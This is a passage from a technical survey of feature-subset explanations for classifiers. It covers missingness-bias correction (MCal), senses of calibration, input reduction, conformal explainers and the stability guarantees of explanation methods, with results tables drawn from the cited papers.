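Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its outputs on masked inputs. It works on the logits, the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities. Fitting it takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a full input and record the class it predicts, whether or not that class is correct.
2. Mask some features at random and run the model again to get the logits z.
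3. Compute corrected logits, R(z) = Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a list of constants, one per class.
4. Adjust W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, −log(corrected probability of the recorded class), averaged over many pairs of full and masked inputs.

For example, suppose the masked scan has logits of 1 for "tumor" and 2 for "healthy", which gives "healthy" a probability of 0.73. If W leaves the logits unchanged and b adds 1.5 to "tumor" and subtracts 0.5 from "healthy", the corrected logits are 2.5 and 1.5, which gives "tumor" a probability of 0.73. Here "calibration" means agreement with the model's own predictions on full inputs, not with observed frequencies.

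The correction has m² + m parameters for m classes, or 20 for the four classes in the brain-scan data. The objective is convex, so any minimum that gradient descent finds is the best possible correction of this form. Fitting took five seconds or less in Sridhar and colleagues' timed runs. With 1,000 classes, the correction would have about a million parameters, and they suggest a simpler W to avoid overfitting.

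The bias depends on how much of the input is missing, so each masking rate has its own corrector, with rates spaced one sixteenth apart for images and one tenth apart for text and tables. A new input goes to the corrector with the nearest rate. This is a drawback for subset selection because two subsets that differ by one feature can go to different correctors, and p(S) may jump for that reason alone.

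The experiments used a vision transformer for medical images, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for medical exam questions, and XGBoost, a method that combines decision trees, for tables of patient data. The results below are missingness bias averaged over masking rates, where lower is better. "Other filler" means using the average colour for images and deleting words for text. "Built-in masking" uses the model's own way of ignoring missing parts.

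| Dataset | Uncorrected | Other filler | Retrained | Built-in masking | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
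| PhysioNet (patient table) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.0814 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| CTG (fetal heart table) | 0.106 | 0.0702 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets, and retraining won on brain scans. Changing the filler helped in some cases and made things much worse in others. (For the tables, the paper describes both fillers as column averages, so it's unclear why those two columns differ.)

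MCal's advantage over retraining is smaller than it looks, because MCal had a separate corrector for every masking rate, while a single retrained model, trained with half its features masked on average, had to handle all the rates. A single MCal corrector typically did worse than retraining. Even so, a correction this small removes most of the measured skew, which suggests that much of the bias is in the outputs and can be corrected without changes deep inside the network.

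*Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) introduces ReCalX, which also adjusts a model's outputs for the inputs that explanation methods create. ReCalX corrects the model's confidence without changing its predictions, whereas MCal can change the predicted class.

### Can the correction hide lost evidence?

MCal learns to reproduce the original class on every masked input, even when the mask covers the tumour, so it might learn to output "tumor" when no tumour is visible. The sufficiency gap would then shrink even though the subset no longer contained the evidence. Counterfactual Training could have the same problem, because it keeps the original label even when 95% of the words are removed.

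The corrector receives only the logits, so two masked scans with identical logits get identical corrected outputs. Completely black scans all produce the same logits, so the corrector cannot recover the individual answer for each one. The cross-entropy is then lowest when the corrector outputs the overall share of each class.

The overall shares can still make a subset look more sufficient than it is. If the model labels 75% of full scans "tumor", a black scan gets a corrected probability of 0.75 for "tumor", and almost any subset looks sufficient for that class. Carton and colleagues found the same problem with empty explanations, and comparing the subset's score with the empty input's would reveal it here too.

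Partial evidence is harder to judge. Suppose a masked scan's logit for "tumor" is only 0.2 higher than the alternative, giving a probability of 0.55. If most training scans with similar logits were originally "tumor", the corrector might multiply the difference by ten and raise the probability to 0.88. That could be right on average but wrong for a scan whose mask hides the tumour. The training masks are random, while an explanation method selects its subsets systematically, so an average that holds for random masks may not hold for those subsets.

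In tests on brain scans with a single corrector, Sridhar and colleagues found that MCal lowered the sufficiency gap for both LIME and SHAP, another method for scoring features. It also lowered what they call sensitivity, which is the same quantity as comprehensiveness. They count this as greater robustness, but by ERASER's standard lower comprehensiveness is worse. Both scores would fall whether MCal removed a false reaction to black patches or restored the original class regardless of what was missing, so the tests don't show which it did.

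A third possibility is that the corrector shrinks all the logits. As written, the paper's formulas for both scores subtract logits, not probabilities, so this would bring both scores closer to zero without changing any prediction.

The paper's accuracy test is more reassuring. Corrected models were at least about as accurate as uncorrected ones at every masking rate, and often more accurate, so the correction uses real information in the logits. But the test averages accuracy over random masks, so it does not separate scans where the tumour is visible from scans where it is hidden. A direct test would mask the tumour and check that the corrected probability of "tumor" falls, then repeat this with healthy tissue masked instead. None of the paper's main experiments does this. Without such a test, there is good evidence that MCal reduces skew in the predicted classes but only weak evidence that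 it makes sufficiency scores more accurate.

### What the alternatives cost

Realistic infilling needs a second, generative model, which can restore the evidence that was removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's masked snout, which a good image generator may redraw. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the snow is hidden, the generator paints more snow, and if the dog is hidden, it may paint snow there too, so the score doesn't reflect the classifier's reliance on snow. They instead compute a filler image for each model, chosen to drive the activations just before the model's final layer to zero. This filler balanced removing information and staying close to the training data better than the others they tested.

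Retraining works well on image networks, but it takes much more computing than MCal and requires access to the model's weights. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four data-centre GPUs to train ResNet-50 and about 12 for a smaller network. Retraining also produces a different model, so an explanation of it may not apply to the one in use. If a model already handles masked inputs well, retraining may be unnecessary. For such models, *F-Fidelity* (2024), which fine-tunes models for evaluation, recommends simpler scores.

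A vision transformer receives an image as a set of patches, so the removal rule can drop patches without replacing them. When Jain and colleagues did this on everyday photographs, predictions no longer drifted towards unrelated classes. For convolutional networks, Balasubramanian and Feizi devised layer masking, which reapplies the mask at every layer and pads the edge of the visible region with averages of neighbouring values. In their test with random patches, average accuracy was 0.577 with layer masking and 0.181 with black filler. Neither method needs retraining, but layer masking requires access to the network's internal layers.

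Layer masking also reduces how much a network can infer from the shape of the removed region. Filling the region with a neutral colour doesn't prevent this. If sunglasses are replaced with grey, for example, the network can still recognise them from their outline. Training ResNet-50 with grey patches made it much more robust to grey filler, but it still relied on the shape of the filled region for some objects.

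Built-in support for missing parts did not always reduce the bias in the medical results. It cut the bias sharply on MedQA but raised it slightly on brain scans and more than doubled it on two of the three tables. XGBoost accepts missing values, but it had little chance to learn how to handle them if its training table had few or none.

MCal takes the least compute to fit of these remedies, and it can work with a model hosted by another provider if that provider returns the logits. The resulting explanation describes the model and corrector together, so anyone who reports a corrected p(S) should also report the uncorrected one.

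## Preserving the model's confidence, and what calibration means here

MCal's designers use "calibration" for agreement with the model's own predictions on full inputs. Choosing a subset involves four other kinds of agreement that also go by that name or a similar one:

| Name | What should agree |
|---|---|
| Probability calibration | The model's stated probabilities and how often it is right |
| Confidence matching | p(S) and p(x) |
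| Confidence indication | The scores in the explanation and p(x) |
| Conformal calibration | A chosen success rate and the share of inputs whose subset keeps the prediction |

Calibration ordinarily means probability calibration. If a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 for many reviews, about 80% of them should be positive. Neural networks are often overconfident, and a common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* notes that such corrections have no formal guarantee. It offers a conformal method that instead outputs a set of labels containing the true one at a rate the user picks, such as 90%.

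Confidence matching doesn't use true labels. Suppose only 60% of the reviews the classifier scores at 0.80 are really positive. The classifier is then overconfident, and {superb, slow}, with p(S) = 0.81, closely reproduces that overconfidence. An explanation of this model should reproduce it, since a subset with p(S) = 0.60 would describe a better-calibrated model. The close match is not evidence that the 0.80 is accurate.

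Calibrating the probabilities doesn't remove the gap between the subset and the full review either. If temperature scaling halves the logits, the probability drops from 0.80 to 0.67 for the full review and from 0.97 to 0.85 for {superb}. The subset's probability is still too high, by 0.18 instead of 0.17.

Some papers use "calibration" even more loosely. *CAREF* (Nithisopa and Panboonyuen, 2026) fine-tunes a language model with a "calibration-aware" penalty that depends on how the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The paper measures accuracy and how closely the model's written explanations resemble reference ones, so its results don't show whether the model's probabilities match observed frequencies. In the best variant, the penalty raised the average resemblance score from 79.98 to 81.00, but the paper acknowledges that this score doesn't fully measure faithfulness.

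### When a subset makes the model too confident

Scores differ in how they treat a subset that makes the model more confident than the full input did. The table shows four of these scores for the four-word review, where p(x) is 0.80. The last column is for an invented subset that puts the model's confidence as far below 0.80 as {superb} puts it above.

| Score | Better when | {superb}, p(S) = 0.97 | {superb, slow}, p(S) = 0.81 | p(S) = 0.63 |
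|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency gap | lower | −0.17 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Clipped, 1 − max(0, gap) | higher | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Absolute difference | lower | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| KL divergence | lower | 0.225 | 0.0003 | 0.068 |

Only the one-sided sufficiency gap gives {superb} a better score for its extra confidence. The clipped score, which *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses as a building block, ignores the extra confidence, and confidence matching and KL divergence both penalise it.

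KL divergence penalises the overshoot more than three times as heavily as the equal shortfall, because at 0.97 the other class's probability has fallen from 0.20 to 0.03. *UNIREX* lists the divergence with the two distributions swapped, which narrows the difference, giving 0.130 for the overshoot and 0.077 for the shortfall. Its experiments used a margin loss instead.

Both conventions are still in use. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) scores explanations of graph classifiers by the signed gap, while *Shapley in Context* (2026), on financial text, uses the absolute change in output after removing the most important features. As with the other disagreements that Shanklin and colleagues describe, the choice depends on what the explanation is meant to show. The signed gap is suitable for showing that the selected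 words support the prediction, and the absolute difference for showing that the other words hardly affect the model's confidence.

A match doesn't prove the second claim, though, because confidence matching can only detect the net effect of what the subset leaves out. If a longer review also contained "moving" and "predictable", and one raised the probability by as much as the other lowered it, a subset without either word would match p(x) even though both words affected the model.

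### Models that stay confident on nonsense

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed that a model may stay confident when given very little of its input. Its method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the word whose removal least lowers the probability of the model's original prediction, and stops before that prediction changes. The method estimates each word's effect from gradients and tracks up to five orders of removal at once to find the shortest remaining input.

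One of their models answered questions about a paragraph of text. It answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When they reduced the question to the single word "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. They left the paragraph intact, so the model may have been picking a likely answer without relying much on the question.

This was typical. On reading comprehension (SQuAD), sentence pairs (SNLI) and questions about images (VQA), input reduction left an average of 1.5 to 2.3 words. The models' confidence fell slightly on the first two tasks and rose on the third. When people were given the reduced inputs, their score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on SQuAD and from 76.1 to 40.6 on VQA.

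Confidence matching would penalise "did" for its overshoot of 0.13, but it doesn't catch every case. Another question, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", was about a paragraph that describes two teams. Removing "Broncos" makes the question unanswerable, because nobody can tell which team it means. But the model's confidence in where the answer starts and ends barely moved, from 0.90 and 0.89 to 0.92 and 0.88, so the shortened question would get an almost perfect score for confidence matching.

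Feng and colleagues seem right to blame the model here rather than the explanation method. If the model ignores the team's name, a subset without the name describes the model accurately, and a developer would want to know about it, though it doesn't explain well why the answer is correct.

Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem, because it fits one number to the model's confidence across all inputs and can't single out the reduced ones. Stopping training earlier didn't help either. Instead, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the models to maximise

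sum over ordinary examples of log p(correct label) + w · sum over reduced examples of H

H is the entropy of the model's output, −Σ p(y) log p(y), which is highest when every label gets the same probability. The weight w was 0.001 or 0.0001. The model therefore learns to predict correctly on ordinary inputs and with low confidence on the fragments that input reduction produced.

| Task | Model accuracy, before → after | Words left, before → after | People's score on reduced inputs, before → after |
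|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.4 → 78.0 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.7 → 51.6 |
| SNLI | 85.7 → 85.7 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 27.7 → 32.4 (entailment), 52.7 → 50.5 (neutral), 60.6 → 63.9 (contradiction) |
| VQA | 61.6 → 61.5 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.6 → 51.9 |

After fine-tuning, the Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on random fragments of the same length did not produce this improvement, so the fragments must be ones that fool the model. The effect on SNLI was small, and people's accuracy on its neutral pairs fell slightly.

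Counterfactual Training, which Hase and colleagues tested, trains the model to answer confidently on heavily masked texts, whereas Feng and colleagues train it to be uncertain on them. The same short subset could therefore look sufficient after one kind of training and insufficient after the other. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts a removal-based explanation as valid only if the model's training covered the altered inputs. Both methods could meet that condition, so it doesn't determine how confident a model should be on a fragment.

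### Training the explanation to indicate confidence

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, use confidence when training a model to generate explanations. Their BERT-based model takes a question or claim together with a document, predicts a label, and gives every sentence a score between 0 and 1. Sentences that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. The basic version learns from the correct labels and the sentences people marked as evidence. They then add as many as three further terms to the training objective, all unweighted.

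The Faithfulness term works on random draws. The model selects each sentence with a probability equal to its score, then predicts the label twice, once from the selected sentences and once from the rest. With t for the target length as a share of the document, the reward is

R = (predictions kept on the selected sentences) − (predictions kept on the rest) − |share selected − t|

Random draws have no gradient, so training uses REINFORCE, a method that makes highly rewarded choices more likely. The last term penalises explanations shorter or longer than the target, whereas the size term in J always favours the shorter subset. The reward depends only on the label, so a selection that keeps the right label with confidence 0.51 gets the same reward as one that keeps it with confidence 0.99.

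Data Consistency is a stability term. It masks a few random words, scores the sentences again, and penalises the absolute difference between the old and new scores. Atanasova and colleagues don't square the difference because the mask will sometimes cover an important word. The scores should then change a lot, and squaring would penalise that change heavily.

Confidence Indication summarises the sentence scores by their maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation. A linear layer predicts the model's confidence from these four numbers, and the loss is

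|model's confidence − confidence predicted from the sentence scores|

This is not confidence matching, because computing the term doesn't involve running the model on the selected sentences. The scores could indicate a confidence of 0.80 even if the model's confidence on the selected sentences alone would be 0.99.

The experiments used the FEVER, MultiRC and film review datasets from ERASER. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for agreement with the sentences people marked, averaged over three training runs.

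| Training | FEVER | MultiRC | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human marking only | 93.9 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| + Faithfulness | 93.3 | 78.6 | 74.9 |
| + Data Consistency | 94.4 | 79.4 | 74.0 |
| + Confidence Indication | 93.8 | 78.1 | 74.3 |
| + all three | 94.3 | 79.6 | 74.4 |
| No human marking | 56.1 | 34.8 | 50.0 |
| No human marking, all three terms | 57.3 | 37.4 | 63.6 |

Atanasova and colleagues found that training for Confidence Indication reduced the average difference between the model's confidence and the score of its top sentence. The difference fell from 0.10 to 0.05 on FEVER, from 0.12 to 0.05 on film reviews, and from 0.05 to 0.04 on MultiRC. Because they had trained for this property, they describe the test as a control. Agreement with people rose by half a point on film reviews, which is within the variation between runs, and fell slightly on the other two datasets.

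The Faithfulness term shows more of a trade-off. On FEVER, the share of cases in which the model made the same prediction from the selected sentences alone rose from 85.1% to 97.4%. But the share in which it both got the label right and found all the evidence fell from 80.1% to 75.4%. The model also made the same prediction from the left-out sentences 83.6% of the time, so the selected ones were rarely necessary.

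One reason is probably that the FEVER model can often guess the verdict from the claim alone. Without the document, the basic model still had an F1 score of 75.6, against 89.3 with it. Almost any selection will then look sufficient, as with the "no attack" comments that Carton and colleagues studied. All three terms lowered the claim-only F1 score, with Data Consistency lowering it to 68.2. Atanasova and colleagues read this as a sign that the model relied more on the document. That reading is less secure than the F1 score suggests, because claim-only accuracy hardly changed with Data Consistency (75.7% before and 75.6% after).

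Data Consistency made the explanations steadier on all three datasets. The average change in sentence scores after masking fell most on MultiRC, from 7.83 to 3.01, and agreement with people also improved there by about a point.

Without human marking, the results were poor. The three terms together helped on film reviews but added little on FEVER, where Data Consistency alone reduced agreement with people from 56.1 to 46.9. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the architecture is the cause, because the model processes the whole document at once, so information from one sentence spreads to the others and all of them look about equally important. The low agreement means that these terms can't replace human marking if the aim is to find the evidence a person would cite, though it doesn't prove that the explanations are unfaithful.

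Training can also reduce the Confidence Indication loss by changing the model's prediction instead of its explanation, because the loss is the difference between two quantities that can both change during training. For one film review, adding the loss left the same sentence as the explanation but changed the prediction from "negative" at 0.99 to "positive" at 0.99, which happened to be correct. Someone who wants to explain a classifier already in use would need to hold its predictions fixed and train only the sentence scores.

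*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) gives further reason for caution about adding explanation terms to a model's training. It found that these terms made explanations more faithful only in some cases, and that better model behaviour didn't imply more faithful explanations.

### Setting a threshold on held-out data

Conformal calibration starts from a success rate instead of a probability. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry take any method that scores pixels and look for the score above which pixels should count as part of the explanation. For a target of 95%, the procedure is:

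1. Score the pixels of every image in a held-out calibration set.
2. For each of these images, find the highest threshold at which the pixels above it still give the original class, with all other pixels set to the average colour.
3. Pick the largest value that about 95% of these thresholds reach or exceed.
4. On a new image, keep every pixel that scores at least that value.

With 999 calibration images, their formula asks for a value that at least 949 of the thresholds reach. (A strict 95% guarantee would need 950, but the difference is negligible at this size.)

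The rule in step 2 is called a conformity function, and Alkhatib and Lowry compare four:

- Pixelwise: the rule as described, which tends to keep scattered pixels.
- Super-Pixels: divides the image into patches of similar pixels and keeps a patch if enough of its pixels pass the threshold.
- Scaled Values: does the same after rescaling each image's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that one threshold means the same thing on every image.
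- Summed Values: adds up the scores from the highest down and records the smallest total that keeps the class.

### What the conformal guarantee covers

The theorem assumes that the calibration images and the new image are drawn independently from the same source. Alkhatib and Lowry state the theorem as a limit of 5% on the chance of leaving out a feature needed to preserve the model's prediction. They also make the stronger claim that the explanation is sufficient with a probability of at least 95%.

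The procedure guarantees, at the chosen rate, that the explanation contains a sufficient subset, but not that the explanation is itself sufficient. The difference matters because adding pixels can change the model's prediction. Suppose the top 10% of pixels in a photo are enough for the model to predict "cat", the top 20% also include part of a dog and produce "dog", and the top 40% produce "cat" again. If the calibrated threshold keeps the top 20%, the explanation counts as a success under the theorem because it contains the sufficient top 10%, even though the model predicts "dog" from it.

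The measured results are consistent with this. With a 95% target, the explanations kept the model's prediction at least 95% of the time in only 29 of 100 combinations of dataset, scoring method and conformity function. This count excludes a dataset of playing cards, where the reported figures for several scoring methods appear to repeat those of another method. Of those 29 combinations, 17 used KernelSHAP, whose explanations covered at least 94% of the image on average. The lowest rate of keeping the prediction was 73.2%, too far below the target to be chance.

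A stricter step 2 would close the gap by choosing the highest threshold for which the class stays the same at that threshold and at every lower one. The guarantee would then cover the explanation itself, though explanations would probably be larger.

FastSHAP, which trains a network to estimate the pixel scores, usually gave the smallest explanations. The table shows its results for a 95% target. Each cell lists the average percentage of the image kept, followed by the percentage of predictions that stayed the same.

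| Dataset | Super-Pixels | Scaled Values | Pixelwise | Summed Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 24.4 / 93.0 | 26.8 / 94.1 | 30.2 / 86.9 | 73.9 / 92.4 |
| Playing cards | 65.8 / 97.0 | 57.0 / 96.6 | 91.3 / 93.6 | 76.3 / 94.0 |
| Dogs and cats | 36.1 / 94.9 | 28.3 / 94.3 | 18.9 / 88.7 | 40.9 / 91.6 |
| Imagenette (everyday objects) | 36.7 / 96.0 | 33.7 / 96.5 | 37.4 / 84.8 | 78.2 / 95.8 |
| Flowers | 94.8 / 92.7 | 90.0 / 91.3 | 99.6 / 98.1 | 99.0 / 95.6 |
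| Pets | 56.6 / 90.5 | 54.7 / 91.2 | 82.3 / 87.6 | 91.0 / 93.2 |

Whole patches mostly worked better than separate pixels. On the flower images, which have 102 classes, no conformity function could remove more than a tenth of the image on average, and an explanation that large explains very little. A higher target makes explanations more reliable but also larger. On the animal photos with Super-Pixels, raising the target to 99% doubled the explanation to 49% of the image and preserved 97.4% of predictions, while lowering it to 85% cut the explanation to 14% and preserved 84.4%.

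Even a fully valid guarantee of this kind holds only on average. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against reading such a rate as a promise about one case, because it describes repeated draws of both the calibration and test data. Success can be far more common for some kinds of input than for others, so a 95% rate over all animal photos could hide a much lower rate for animals in unusual surroundings.

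The guarantee also depends on the filler. Alkhatib and Lowry say their subsets preserve the prediction "regardless of the information carried by the excluded features", but the procedure only fills those features with the average colour, so it doesn't test for logical sufficiency. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, draw a similar distinction for texts of varying length. A prediction can stay positive when every word except "great" is deleted, but "great" doesn't guarantee a positive prediction, because the word also appears in "not great".

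Finally, step 2 preserves the class without checking the confidence, so a text version would accept {superb}. The mathematics would also allow step 2 to look for the highest threshold at which p(S) stays within 0.05 of p(x). *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) similarly extends the conformal approach, with a lower bound on an explanation's faithfulness and an upper bound on its instability. It keeps these bounds separate from the usual guarantee on predictions, because a model's predictions can meet their target in conditions where its explanations are no longer faithful.

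## Keeping explanations stable when the input changes slightly

If someone corrects a typo in a film review and the explanation changes from "superb" to "ending", a reader will doubt both explanations. Researchers call an explanation "stable" if it avoids this, but they use the word for at least three different properties.

**Input stability** means that the method chooses the same subset after a small change to the input. Let S(x) be the subset chosen for x, and measure how far two subsets A and B agree by

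overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is 1 for identical subsets and 0 for subsets with nothing in common. Then

input stability = lowest overlap(S(x), S(x′)) over all x′ close to x

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* instead divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. The Data Consistency term that Atanasova and colleagues added to training applies a similar idea to sentence scores.

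**Rerun stability** means the method chooses the same subset when rerun on the same input. LIME and SHAP depend on random sampling, so two runs can give different results.

rerun stability = average overlap(S_a(x), S_b(x)) over pairs of runs a and b

**Added-feature stability** means that the prediction from S survives when other features return. With f(T) for the class the model predicts from the features in T alone, the condition is

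f(T) = f(S) for every T that contains S and at most r more features of x

The number r is called the radius. Logical sufficiency lets the other features take any value, but here they can only return to their original values. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example of an explanation that is not stable. A vision transformer predicts "goldfish" from a quarter of a photo, but adding a single patch changes the prediction to "axolotl".

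### How much reruns differ

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran several explanation methods 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets. This gave a distribution of scores for every feature. They compare the distributions p and q of two features by

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance d is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. A subset passes their test if d is at least 0.9 between every feature inside it and every feature outside it.

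Longer subsets were sometimes more reproducible than the shortest one. On a dataset about customers leaving a company, about 60% of LIME's top-six subsets passed, but only about 30% of its top-four subsets did. Presumably the scores of the fourth and fifth features were often too close to separate. Someone who wants a short explanation might therefore do better with six features than with four.

SHAP's rankings were generally more stable than LIME's, and on two datasets its scores were practically identical across runs. Conti and colleagues note that drawing more samples makes such methods nearly deterministic, so a user can often get more consistent results across runs by using more computing.

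### The Path-Sufficient Explanations Method

Searching for the smallest sufficient subset can produce explanations that are hard to use. If the original class is also the model's default, a few stray pixels may be enough to preserve the prediction. Luss and Dhurandhar (2021), in *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations*, add that a reader who finds the smallest subset too sparse can't necessarily get a slightly larger one, because there may be no sufficient subset of nearly the same size that contains it. Repeating the search with a weaker preference for small subsets may return quite different features.

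Their Path-Sufficient Explanations Method (PSEM) instead builds a sequence of explanations, starting from the full input s₀ = x. Each explanation is a copy of the input with some values lowered or set to zero. At step i, the method looks for the s that minimises

a·L(s) + b_i·(sum of the values in s) + c·‖s − s_{i−1}‖²

L(s) is the highest probability of any other class minus the probability of the original class, and it stops falling once the original class leads by a set margin. The second term favours sparse explanations, with a weight b_i that increases along the path, and the last term penalises large jumps. No value in s may exceed its value in the previous explanation, so a feature that has disappeared cannot return.

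The experiments compared PSEM with LIME and with CEM-PP, an earlier method that searches for a small sufficient subset. Luss and Dhurandhar made paths for both by varying their sparsity settings. These are the averages for 64 newsgroup posts:

| Method | Words used at steps 1 to 4 | Share of words also in the previous step, steps 2 to 4 | Predictions kept at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 36.3, 14.2, 6.7, 3.7 | 99.6%, 99.3%, 99.7% | 63.6% |
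| CEM-PP | 44.6, 3.6, 6.0, 6.8 | 100%, 48.7%, 64.8% | 100% |
| PSEM | 44.6, 34.0, 13.2, 7.3 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% |

CEM-PP's explanations shrank from 45 words to four and then grew again, and about half the words at step 3 were new. On photos of celebrities, fewer than half of the regions in its last explanation had appeared in the previous one. PSEM's scores are perfect by definition, so the useful finding is how erratic CEM-PP's explanations were.

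The path is not always gradual, because the method penalises large jumps without forbidding them. For one credit applicant, the age of the oldest account fell from 207 months to 165.5 over four steps and then to 11.3 in the fifth. A path can also start from a prediction that the model would make without any evidence. The model misclassified one medical post as being about cars. Luss and Dhurandhar read the surviving words "bought", "new" and "use" as signs of a car advertisement, but the model also predicted "cars" for an empty text.

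In the user study, 37 people with quantitative backgrounds saw explanations of handwritten digits from two models, one 99.9% accurate and the other 60.2%. They knew the two predictions and had to say which model had made which, or that they could not tell. They were right 58.9% of the time with PSEM, 43.5% with LIME and 41.1% with CEM-PP, and PSEM's lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant. But PSEM showed a series of images where the other methods showed one, so some of the benefit may come from seeing more images. Comparing PSEM with a CEM-PP path would have separated the effect of the method from the effect of showing more images.

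*When Stability Meets Sufficiency* (Luss and Dhurandhar, 2024) describes its sequence of shrinking explanations as stable. This stability applies as the explanation shrinks, and the sequence may still change when someone edits the input. It is closer to added-feature stability, because following the sequence in reverse adds features back to the smallest subset until the input is complete, with the class preserved at each recorded step. Other ways of adding the features back may pass through a different class.

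### Guarantees from smoothing

Checking every way to add features back to S is impossible for most inputs, since 50 features outside S give 2⁵⁰ combinations. Xue and colleagues avoided this check in 2023 by changing the model. Their method, Multiplicative Smoothing, makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature in a copy with probability ρ, and averages the model's outputs over the copies.

Averaging limits the effect of any one feature. A feature added to S appears in only a share ρ of the copies, and in each of those it can change a class's probability by at most 1. The average therefore changes by at most ρ. Adding r features can lower the leading class by at most rρ and raise the runner-up by the same amount, so the prediction is safe as long as

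r ≤ (p₁ − p₂) / (2ρ)

where p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed probabilities of the top two classes given S. With ρ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.10, the limit is 1.5, which guarantees stability for one added feature. Even complete confidence would guarantee only two. To guarantee ten, ρ could be at most 0.05, and the model would then receive about a twentieth of an already small subset.

If each feature were included in a copy independently at random, computing the exact average would take 2ⁿ runs of the model. Xue and colleagues avoid this by making the inclusions depend on each other. In effect, they place the features at random points on a circle and rotate an arc covering a share ρ of it through 64 positions, keeping only the features inside the arc at each position. Each feature still appears in a share ρ of the copies, which is all the proof requires.

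They also define a guarantee for removing up to r features outside S from the full input, using the same formula with the probabilities for the full input. On 2,000 photos, these radii were larger than those for adding features to S, because the model is usually more confident when it receives more of the image. An automated search for counterexamples on 250 photos suggested that predictions often stayed the same when as much as half the image was changed. The proven radii were therefore probably far smaller than the true ones, although the search could have missed some failures.

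Smoothing reduced accuracy, particularly for ResNet-50. The guarantee covers explanations of the smoothed classifier, not those of the original.

### Soft stability

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replaced the requirement that every addition preserve the prediction with a measure of how many do:

τ_r = Pr[f(T) = f(S)]

T is drawn uniformly from all the sets that add at most r features to S. They call τ_r the stability rate, and a rate of 1 is the older, "hard" version. To estimate it, their algorithm:

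1. Draws a number of features to add, between 0 and r, in proportion to how many sets of that size exist.
2. Picks that many features at random from outside S and adds them.
3. Runs the model and records whether the prediction matches the one from S.
4. Repeats this N times and reports the share of matches.

The estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − η if

N ≥ ln(2/η) / (2ε²)

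For ε = η = 0.1, the bound gives 150 runs. Subercaseaux and colleagues use the same bound for probabilistic sufficiency. The procedure works on any classifier and doesn't require smoothing.

In tests on 2,000 photos and 10,653 tweets, the new method gave informative guarantees at radii where smoothing could guarantee nothing. Its guarantees are weaker, though, because they allow some additions to change the prediction. On photos, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and every method beat random selection. On tweets, the methods had similar rates.

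The stability rate can be high even when adding one particular feature always changes the prediction. In the photo experiments, each image had 196 patches and the explanation contained 49, leaving 147 outside. Suppose adding one of those 147 always changes the prediction and adding any of the others has no effect. At r = 3, a random addition includes that patch only about 2% of the time, so the stability rate is about 98% even though the hard radius is zero. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are statistical and may not be enough where the stakes are high.

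Their certificate for hard stability has the same weakness. It requires testing at least ln(η)/ln(1 − ε) random additions, which is 22 for ε = η = 0.1. If all of them preserve the prediction, it certifies that at most a share ε of additions would change it. In the example above, all 22 random additions would preserve the prediction about 64% of the time.

Mild smoothing is still useful. Keeping each feature with a probability of at least 0.5 generally raised the stability rate, most clearly for the ResNets. Accuracy was much higher at 0.5 than at 0.25, where the older method can guarantee stability for at most two added features. The image and language transformers lost accuracy more gradually than the ResNets, and Jin and colleagues attribute this to random masking during the transformers' training. They also prove that smoothing improves a lower bound on the stability rate by multiplying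 the bound's distance from 1 by ρ. At ρ = 0.5, a bound of 0.60 would become 0.80. However, the proof assumes that the model's distance from its decision boundary stays fixed, and smoothing can reduce that distance.

### Zorro

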